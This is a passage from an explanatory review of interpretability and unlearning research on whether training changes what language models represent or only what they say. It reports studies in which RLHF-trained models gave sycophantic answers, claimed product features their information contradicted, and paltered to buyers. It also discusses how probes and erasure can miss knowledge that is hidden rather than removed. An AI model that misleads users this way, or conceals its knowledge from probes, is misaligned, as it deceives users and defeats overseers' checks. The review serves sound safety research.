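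One experiment comes close to testing whether the models use the information that the probes detect. The researchers took the difference of means from the same pairs of statements and added it to the activations while the models answered. The share of facts recovered rose from 69% to 85% for Qwen3-32B and from 26% to 40% for the smaller model. The direction evidently affects whether the models state what they know, but it may represent a general tendency to be accurate rather than the truth of each claim. Another possible explanation is that adding it disrupted the suppression in a nonspecific way, because putting random conversations into the prompt and fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful. If such changes can weaken the suppression, it may not depend closely on truth.

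### Instructions not to mention something

Unlike training, telling a model not to mention something changes no weights, so it cannot remove anything the model has learned. The instruction also usually names the forbidden subject, so a model told to avoid knives processes the word "knives" before it answers. A model trained to refuse may do so without retrieving the secret, as in the secret-word model.

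In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) measured how readable a forbidden concept remains inside a model. The title refers to a psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. They chose 17 concepts, including weapons, passwords and self-harm, and wrote 136 ordinary requests, such as describing an arctic environment. Each request had five versions, which either left the concept out, asked the model to include it, forbade it by name, forbade it through a description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or forbade something unrelated. For each concept, they trained probes to recognise text about it, and they excluded replies in which the model disobeyed.

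In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's score for a concept averaged 0.16 when the prompt left it out, 0.76 when the prompt asked for it, and 0.79 when the prompt forbade it by name. These figures come from layer 1, where the forbidden and absent versions differed most, with activations averaged over all tokens. That average includes the tokens of the forbidden word itself, which a probe should be able to find in the first layer after the model has read them. The descriptions are a better test, and they still scored 0.66. However, they were written to evoke the concept, so this score is better evidence that the model understood the instruction than that the concept persisted despite it.

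Readings from the final token alone, which don't average in the forbidden word, suggest that the concept fades. When the prompt forbade the concept by name, the difference from the version without it peaked at 0.28 in layer 3 and then shrank in deeper layers. The concept stayed readable throughout when the prompt asked for it. Overall, forbidden concepts were much more readable than absent ones but less readable than requested ones, so the models did not show the stronger rebound that the psychological finding would predict. The ordering was the same in two other open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, when the prompts used descriptions.

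The forbidden concept influenced the replies only slightly. No replies explicitly mentioned the concept when the prompt forbade it by name, compared with 10% when the prompt left it out. But the replies were closer to the concept in meaning than replies to prompts without it, by 0.012 on the similarity measure. For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. A person who knows which subject to avoid could produce the same effect by picking a related one.

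The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They expected the forbidden words to receive more attention than they did when the prompt requested the concept. On average they received slightly less, although a few components in the middle layers gave them more. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may have to keep a forbidden concept active in order to avoid it, but they leave open whether the representation helps the model avoid the concept or is merely present while it does so. The experiment has little bearing on whether suppressed beliefs survive, because a model can represent the concept of a white bear without representing any claim about white bears as true.

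## Whether preference training changes what a model represents or only what it says

A model can learn to say things that contradict what it represents even if nobody trains it to deny anything. Most chat models go through preference training, which adjusts them towards replies that people rate highly. In the standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Raters see the replies but not the model's activations, so a reply that contradicts what the model represents can score as highly as one that matches it.

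Preference training can reward a false answer more than a true one. Suppose a user says that Australia's capital is Sydney and asks the model to confirm it. Some raters will prefer a reply that agrees. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

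The mathematics of RLHF shows why the habit can grow without any change in belief. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible solution to that problem is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of reply y to prompt x, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model agrees about Sydney 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, and agreement earns 2β more reward. The odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e², or 1.85, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. Like the fine-tuning loss, this formula depends only on outputs, so nothing in it requires the model to lose the fact that the capital is Canberra.

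*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF as amplifying agreement when agreeing replies already tend to earn more reward. It argues that no amount of preference data can fix this, because a choice between two replies cannot fully express what the rater values. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), however, proposes a change to training that prevents agreement from increasing. A measured rise or fall in agreement is a change in what the model says, and doesn't show whether what it represents has changed.

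Preference training that makes a model sycophantic may well leave its representation of the facts intact, since the model still needs it to answer the many users who express no opinion or a correct one.

### Moving a probe from the base model to the chat model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the truth direction survives post-training in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They fitted a difference-of-means probe to a base model's activations and applied it unchanged to the chat model's activations. They then compared its accuracy with that of a probe fitted to the chat model itself. Directions in the two models can be compared because the chat model began as a copy of the base model. If post-training had erased the truth direction or rotated it far enough, the base model's probe would have done little better than guessing on the chat model.

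The statements covered six topics. For each topic, the researchers fitted the probe to the other five and tested it on the one left out, so the test also measured whether the probe generalized to a new topic. The table gives the accuracy of both probes on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Statements about | Llama, chat model's probe | Llama, base model's probe | Mistral, chat model's probe | Mistral, base model's probe |
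|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 84.2% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The largest loss is 2.3 percentage points, or about four statements in a set of 164 about animals. The base model's probe did better than the chat model's own probe in seven of the twelve comparisons.

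The base model's direction also changed the chat model's answers. Du and colleagues added each model's direction to the chat model's activations to change "FALSE" to "TRUE" or the reverse, and scored the result on a scale where 1 means the model became certain of the opposite answer. In Llama, the chat model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88 across the six topics, and the base model's scored between 0.66 and 0.90.

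Passing this test is informative because a direction can fail it, as the researchers found when they repeated it with the direction that governs refusal. The Llama chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction cut it only to 95%. Post-training had therefore created a largely new mechanism for refusing, while leaving the truth direction almost unchanged.

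When Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into the chat model, the chat model could nearly always use the facts they encoded. Copying in the other direction often failed. Training seems to have kept the base model's representations of facts and added new ones that the base model cannot use. A probe fitted to the base model might miss the new ones.

The results support the view that post-training changes what a model says about ordinary facts more than what it represents. They do not isolate the effect of preference training, because the chat models had gone through every stage of post-training. The statements were simple and uncontroversial, and no user was pressing for a particular answer. Preference training gives little reward for wrong answers about which country a city is in, so we would least expect it to damage a model's representations of facts like these.

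### Answers that change to please the user

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science and mathematics questions with no further context, then asked them again with a short biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. They matched each lie with an honest example that had the same question and biography, but in which the user's answer agreed with the model's original one.

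They also wrote four other kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. They fitted probes to these statements and tested the probes on the sycophancy examples. The table gives the AUROC for telling honest answers from sycophantic ones.

| Model | AUROC before post-training | AUROC after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
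| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so post-training removed half of the larger model's advantage over guessing and more than half of the smaller one's. Despite this drop, the chat model's activations still distinguish sycophantic answers from honest ones. When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to every kind of example together, including sycophancy, it worked about as well on each kind as the best probe fitted to a single kind.

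A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with true statements at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0). Before post-training, honest answers to opinionated users lie at (1, 2) and sycophantic ones at (−1, −2). A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four groups correctly. Post-training then moves the honest answers to (0, 2) and the sycophantic ones to (0, −2). The old probe now scores both of these groups zero, so it cannot distinguish them. A probe that adds the two numbers still classifies all four groups correctly. Post-training has reorganised the representation in the sense that the information has moved relative to ordinary truth but is still present.

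To compare two probes' directions, w_A and w_B, the researchers used

w_A · Σw_B / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

where Σ describes how the test activations vary. The result is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same texts. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer from one kind of truth to another (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary angle between the directions was a much poorer guide (R² = 0.56). Probes for definitions and for facts about the world had nearly perpendicular directions by the ordinary measure, yet transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. By the better measure, the sycophancy probe and the probe for other truths were less alike after post-training in all three Llama models tested.

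Du and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They compared the same direction across two models, using ordinary facts, whereas Ying and colleagues compared different kinds of truth within each model. The direction for ordinary facts can stay the same while sycophantic answers move away from it. A truth probe can therefore pass every test on city names after post-training and still miss most cases where the model tells a user what they want to hear.

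The evidence for reorganisation has some weaknesses. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights, so it depends partly on the fitting method. Transfer was also imperfect before post-training, with an AUROC of 0.74, which is too low for a reliable detector. And a probe that works on everything may be adding together several narrower features, as the probe in the two-number example does, rather than using a single feature for truth.

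Ying and colleagues consider this last possibility because of how steering affected the 8-billion-parameter chat model's answers. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. An observer can use the general direction to tell whether an answer is truthful, but this experiment gives no evidence that the model relies on it to answer truthfully.

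The "lies" may also not have been lies. A user's doctorate is evidence that the user is right, so a model that defers to an expert may have changed its estimate of the answer. Its new answer would then be honest by the definition Friedl and colleagues use. An ordinary truth probe would rate such an answer as true and score close to 0.5, which is roughly what happened. The 70-billion-parameter model gave in only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was confident, as we would expect if it were weighing the evidence reasonably. The results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had originally been right or had given its answer a probability above 0.5, but the model could have changed its estimate in those cases too. The probe that detects sycophancy might be detecting disagreement with the user instead of insincerity.

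Studies of individual layers have not settled this question. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measured how strongly a model preferred the correct answer to the user's wrong one at each layer. When the prompt contained the user's opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. The model may have been persuaded, or it may not retrieve the fact when its response doesn't require it, like the model that refused to reveal its secret word. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) objects that such work identifies a band of layers without showing how the user's opinion takes effect.

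### Claims that stop following belief

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the separation more directly. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to contradict it, a bullshitter can ignore it.

In their main experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant. The customer sees three products and their prices, and asks which of them has some feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant's prompt also lists the products' features. The researchers varied whether this list gave the feature as present, absent or not specified for the cheapest product. Another model then judged whether the assistant claimed that this product had the feature. The table shows how often the assistant made that claim before and after RLHF training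 aimed at users' immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, both models usually claimed that the product had the feature even when their prompt contradicted this. Before training, one assistant that was asked for an OLED screen replied that two of the televisions did not specify a panel type. After training, it praised the deeper blacks that those two "could potentially deliver".

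To find out whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its beliefs. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability of the first token of its answer as its degree of belief, p. With y equal to 1 when the assistant claims that the product has the feature and 0 when it does not, their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

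where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs exactly. A consistent liar would also score close to 0, because a correlation of −1 is as strong as one of +1. An index of 1 means that claims have no linear relation to beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The researchers conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as uncommitted to reporting it.

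The experiment estimates the model's belief from its output probabilities, not from its activations. It therefore shows that a model can give a customer one answer and imply another when answering a multiple-choice question, so the information is hidden rather than removed. Because the information comes from the prompt, the result doesn't show what happens to facts that a model learned in pretraining.

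The training also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns and omitting its risks. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent in the marketplace, and its estimated harm to the buyer nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. Truth probes are poorly suited to catching it because every sentence in such a reply can be true.

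### How much of the gap requires a look inside

A probe that is more accurate than a model's answers may not show that the model represents more than it states, because the probe has usually been trained on labelled examples of the task and the model has had none. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined individual disagreements between probes and answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. These models are far behind current ones, so the study is now useful mainly for its categories of disagreement.

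Liu and colleagues used "deception" only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong, and the term does not imply that the model intends anything. In what they call confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. The third category, heterogeneity, covers cases where the probe and the model do well on different questions. Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three question sets and common only on CREAK, a set of factual claims on which the probe also made many errors.

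Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time. If the probe had only been reading the belief behind the model's answers, combining the two should not have improved accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct answers also beat the probe on two of the three sets. These results suggest that probes and answers draw on partly different information, and they give little support to the idea of a suppressed belief.

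Gekhman and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a real gap, because their probe beat every output-based measure in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The best output-based measure was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Llama's gap was small because this measure did so well for it. Llama could often recognise a correct answer that it was unlikely to write, so anyone who could ask the right question and see the probabilities could get at much of its knowledge. Gemma's gap was much larger and is harder to explain this way.

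Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the gap between what a model represents and what it says comes mostly from the model's threshold for answering yes rather than no. They gave models a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single change of meaning made the other half invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" to all of them. Yet a probe tested on forms of argument it had not trained on separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

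Let the margin be the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers:

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

When these are the only two options, the model answers "YES" whenever the margin m is above zero. Suppose m is 9 for a valid conclusion and 6 for an invalid one. The model answers "YES" to both, although it has ranked them correctly. Moving the threshold from 0 to 7.5 would make both answers correct. The small model behaved this way. Its margins were all positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they were usually higher for valid conclusions. The researchers chose a new threshold using 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each form.

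| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a new threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. The largest model scored low on written answers because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Adding four worked examples to the small model's prompt raised its accuracy to about the same level as the new threshold did, mainly by moving the average margin to almost exactly zero.

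Villuri and colleagues therefore accept that these models represent more than their answers show, but hold that an observer can recover nearly all of it from output probabilities. Recovering the small remainder does seem to require reading activations. On the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe was right 63.4% of the time. The remainder was larger on a task about following short routes on a grid, which the smallest model could only partly do. There the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. When the researchers replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the margins of larger models sometimes ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

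Their explanation doesn't directly apply to Gekhman and colleagues' result. That study compared rankings of answers to the same question, and a misplaced threshold can't produce a ranking gap like Gemma's, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Villuri and colleagues raise a separate problem for studies of answers that models write freely. In their test, ten visible features of the text, including its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A fair test of hidden knowledge has to check whether probes predict correctness better than both the visible text and the output probabilities.

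By this standard, some evidence about sycophancy is incomplete. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe predicted sycophancy 15.2 percentage points more accurately than a classifier given the model's written reasoning. In Qwen models the two were about equally accurate, except when the model leaned strongly towards the user's answer. The Llama result shows that the text alone can miss signs of sycophancy, but output probabilities might have revealed them too.

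In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the 0.6-billion-parameter base model was already biased towards "YES", so preference training did not create the bias. The 4-billion-parameter base model did not have it. But preference training could shift a threshold in the same way, which is another possible explanation for the marketplace result. Suppose an assistant's beliefs about ten products are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and it claims that a product has the feature whenever its belief is above 0.5. Its Bullshit Index is 0.13. If training lowers the threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, a larger increase than Liang and colleagues measured, even though every claim still depends entirely on belief.

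The marketplace figures suggest that training greatly shifted Llama-3-8B's threshold for claiming a product feature and also made its claims less sensitive to whether the product had that feature. Before training, the odds that the model would claim a feature were about 52 times as high when the product had it as when it did not. After training, they were about 21 times as high. A ratio of 1 would mean that the claims did not depend on the facts at all.

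## Removing a representation from a trained model

Training based only on a model's outputs often leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so developers who want to remove it need methods that act on it more directly. They first have to choose what to remove. In the Canberra example, this could be the model's knowledge that Canberra is Australia's capital, or its general ability to tell true statements from false ones.

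Removing a model's general ability to judge whether statements are true would not remove a particular fact, because the model can retrieve the fact without making that judgement. The small transformers trained on an artificial language memorised the correct attributes long before they developed a truth direction. A model that lost its truth direction might still complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra".

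The removal would also damage many other abilities. Llama's predictions depended on whether the preceding text was true, so a model that could not represent this would predict text less well. The same information should help a model correct a user's mistake, find an error in its own calculation or choose between two documents that disagree. The censored Qwen model could recognise most of its own false answers, and would probably lose that ability too.

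Most existing methods target something between these two. They either erase a property that many texts share or are meant to remove everything a model has learned about a subject.

### Erasing a property from the activations

Concept erasure is a mathematical edit to activations that makes a chosen property unreadable to a stated class of probes. The edit is an extra calculation between two layers, and the model's weights stay as they were. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an influential version called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It begins by training a linear probe to read the property. If w is the probe's direction, the method subtracts from every activation x the part that lies along w:

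x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

Now w · x′ = 0 for every activation, so this probe gives the same output for all of them. Other directions may still encode the property, so the method trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

The eight activations used earlier to compare two truth probes show how this works. The true statements were at (5, 3), (−1, −3), (3, −1) and (1, 1), and the false ones at (1, 3), (−5, −3), (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe with direction w = (5, −4) classifies all eight correctly. For the activation (5, 3), w · x is 13 and w · w is 41, so the edit subtracts 13/41 of w and leaves (3.41, 4.27). Editing all eight activations this way puts them on a single line, but a new probe can still classify six of them correctly from their positions along it. A second round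 removes that line too and moves every activation to (0, 0), so no probe can read the truth of the statements or anything else about them.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduces a method that erases a property in one step with the smallest possible change. The paper proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group, such as true statements or false statements, has the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation. Because the usual training losses are convex, varying the outputs around that average cannot lower the expected loss. If true and false statements have the same average activation, the probe therefore does best by giving every statement the same output.

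The edit only has to make the averages equal. LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the part along which the group averages differ, and finally reverses the rescaling:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales, P picks out the part to remove and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the example, the averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so only the first number needs to change. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second number, which is the best linear estimate of the first number from the second. This keeps more of the original pattern than setting the first number to zero would.

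| Edit | (5, 3) becomes | Average squared change | Best linear probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (3.41, 4.27) | 3.5 | Six of eight correct |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 14.0 | No better than guessing |
| Setting the first number to zero | (0, 3) | 9.0 | No better than guessing |
| LEACE | (2.4, 3) | 5.8 | No better than guessing |

Real activations show the same difference. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already reported that a single projection based on group averages hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

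### The cost of erasing a general property

Because LEACE changes activations so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edit for the first layer, apply it, compute the next layer's activations from the edited ones and fit the next edit to those. By contrast, applying INLP to several layers makes a model output gibberish.

Researchers used scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. As a control, they erased the same number of randomly chosen directions. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

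| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | Parts of speech erased | Guessing from token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information more than doubled the loss in every case, while erasing random directions barely changed it. After the part-of-speech erasure, the larger Pythia model predicted text worse than a method that ignores context. An older erasure method raised the loss even more in all the models, so part of the increase in any such experiment may come from the edit itself rather than from removing the property.

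This is the best available indication of what erasing truth throughout a model might do, but it is only an analogy. Erasing truth should raise the average loss much less, because truth matters to relatively few words, while grammar constrains nearly all of them. The harm would be concentrated in tasks that depend on accuracy. Belrose and colleagues leave concepts much narrower than parts of speech to future work. A single fact, such as Australia's capital, would be difficult to erase with their method because it needs many labelled examples that share the property being erased.

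### What erasure leaves behind

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose the true statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the false ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Later layers of a model can perform nonlinear calculations like this. In Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiment, on word vectors, a linear probe distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds of it. A small neural network trained on the edited vectors still reached 85.0%.

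*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to close this gap by using a neural network as the probe in each round of erasure. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any such method can prevent every nonlinear function from recovering the property without severely damaging the activations, unless the developers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the property in encrypted form.

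The guarantee covers convex losses but not every way of scoring a probe, so a linear probe can sometimes still detect the erased concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can be informative as measured by AUROC even when its average is the same for both classes. The same is true of accuracy. Suppose a probe's scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four true statements, and −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four false ones. Both groups average 0, yet counting every positive score as "true" classifies six of the eight statements correctly.

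The averages may also be equal over a whole dataset but differ within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses. Something similar may have happened when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession from the result. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained it on the edited activations. By the same reasoning, an edit fitted to statements on many subjects could leave truth readable among statements about capital cities.

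Models also hold redundant copies of information. If truth is erased from the activations over a sentence's full stop, a later layer can work it out again from the activations over the city and country. *Amnesic Probing* tested for this kind of recovery by erasing part-of-speech information at one layer and training new probes on later layers. When the erasure was in any of the first seven layers and the model could see the words, the later probes were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Erasing the information at every layer deals with this linear recovery, but not with information in nonlinear form.

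Even a perfect edit to the activations would not change the weights that compute the property. A developer can keep the edit in place when it runs the model on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the original weights can run the model without it.

### Features trained to defeat a classifier

Developers can instead train the network so that a classifier fails to read the property. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early warning about relying on this method in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained small networks to predict things about Twitter messages, such as whether a message was positive or mentioned another user. Each network turned a message into a list of features, from which a second classifier tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. Training rewarded the network for doing its main task well and for making the second classifier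 fail.

The second classifier's accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance on these balanced datasets, so the training appeared to have worked. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the features and trained a new classifier on them, with the same design and data.

| Main task | Property | Fresh classifier, ordinary training | Fresh classifier, after training to hide the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the message positive? | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
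| Does it mention another user? | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Does it mention another user? | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Does it mention another user? | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training removed some of the information, but in every case the fresh classifier detected more of it than the original one. In the first row, the original classifier scored 49.0% and the fresh one 56.0%. A fresh classifier reached 59.7% on messages that neither the network nor the original classifier had seen. Larger classifiers, stronger penalties and groups of classifiers helped in some cases, but no combination removed the property completely. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the score of the classifier used in training "cannot be trusted" and that researchers should check the result with a separately trained one.

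These networks were tiny by current standards, but the same problem applies to any attempt to train a language model to lower a truth probe's reading. The model can keep the representation in a form the probe does not detect, so a low reading does not prove that the representation was removed.

### Unlearning by changing the weights

Unlearning methods change a model's weights using two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge that developers want to remove, and the retain set contains material on which the model should behave as before. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text in the forget set. It minimises

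L_GA = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of answer y to prompt x. This quantity has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. The training therefore goes on pushing at full strength after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own soon left a model writing gibberish.

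Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method for training on people's preferences. That method raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. NPO treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer with no preferred answer beside it. It minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log[1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β]

where π₀ is the original model and β is a positive constant. In words, the loss is high while the model gives the forbidden answer about as much probability as it originally did, and levels off at zero as that probability disappears.

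To see what difference this makes, let r be the ratio π/π₀. The push that NPO applies is the push from gradient ascent multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, r and the multiplier are both 1, so NPO and gradient ascent push equally hard. Suppose the original model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, and training has lowered this to 0.009. Then r is 0.01 and, with β = 1, the multiplier is about 0.02. NPO has nearly stopped lowering the probability, while gradient ascent is still pushing at full strength.

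Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. They measured forgetting by how closely the model's behaviour resembled that of a model trained without those authors. Earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of the authors without badly degrading the model. NPO, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, gave reasonable results when forgetting half.

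NPO's stability may also limit how much it removes. Once the answer has become improbable, the gradient reaching the earlier layers shrinks, as in the three-number model of fine-tuning, so those layers may continue to retrieve "Canberra".

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations instead. It came from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the method, it trains the model to produce a meaningless activation whenever it reads text from the forget set. In symbols, it minimises

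average over forget set of ‖h(x) − c u‖² + α × average over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x) is the model's activation at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the original model's activation there, u is a random direction of length 1, and c and α are constants. The left-hand term replaces the activations for hazardous text with the same fixed vector, whatever the text is about. The right-hand term keeps the activations for other text close to what they were. An adaptive variant covered in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) adjusts c to the size of the original activations.

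One edition of Li and colleagues' paper calls the method CUT. CUT's target is the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic and "You are an expert at" the same topic, instead of a random direction. The table shows that edition's results. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
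| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Zephyr's average score for general knowledge hides sharp drops in introductory virology and computer security, so the method also removed harmless knowledge close to the target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such problems to pushing representations without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge.

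Li and colleagues also tested whether the model might retain knowledge without stating it. They trained linear probes on half of the questions, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. They took this as evidence that the method did more than hide the information. They then searched automatically for a prompt that would elicit the answer to one question from each subject. The search succeeded against the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500.

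The method may not have deleted the knowledge, because Li and colleagues updated the weights of only three layers and left anything stored in the other layers' weights intact. Scrambling activations can prevent the model from using that knowledge and cause a probe to fail without deleting the knowledge itself.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that looks past the activations to the weights. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the unlearning removed the answer, the final weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been had the founding year been 1949. An observer with unlimited ability to analyse the weights could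 then learn nothing from them about the year:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

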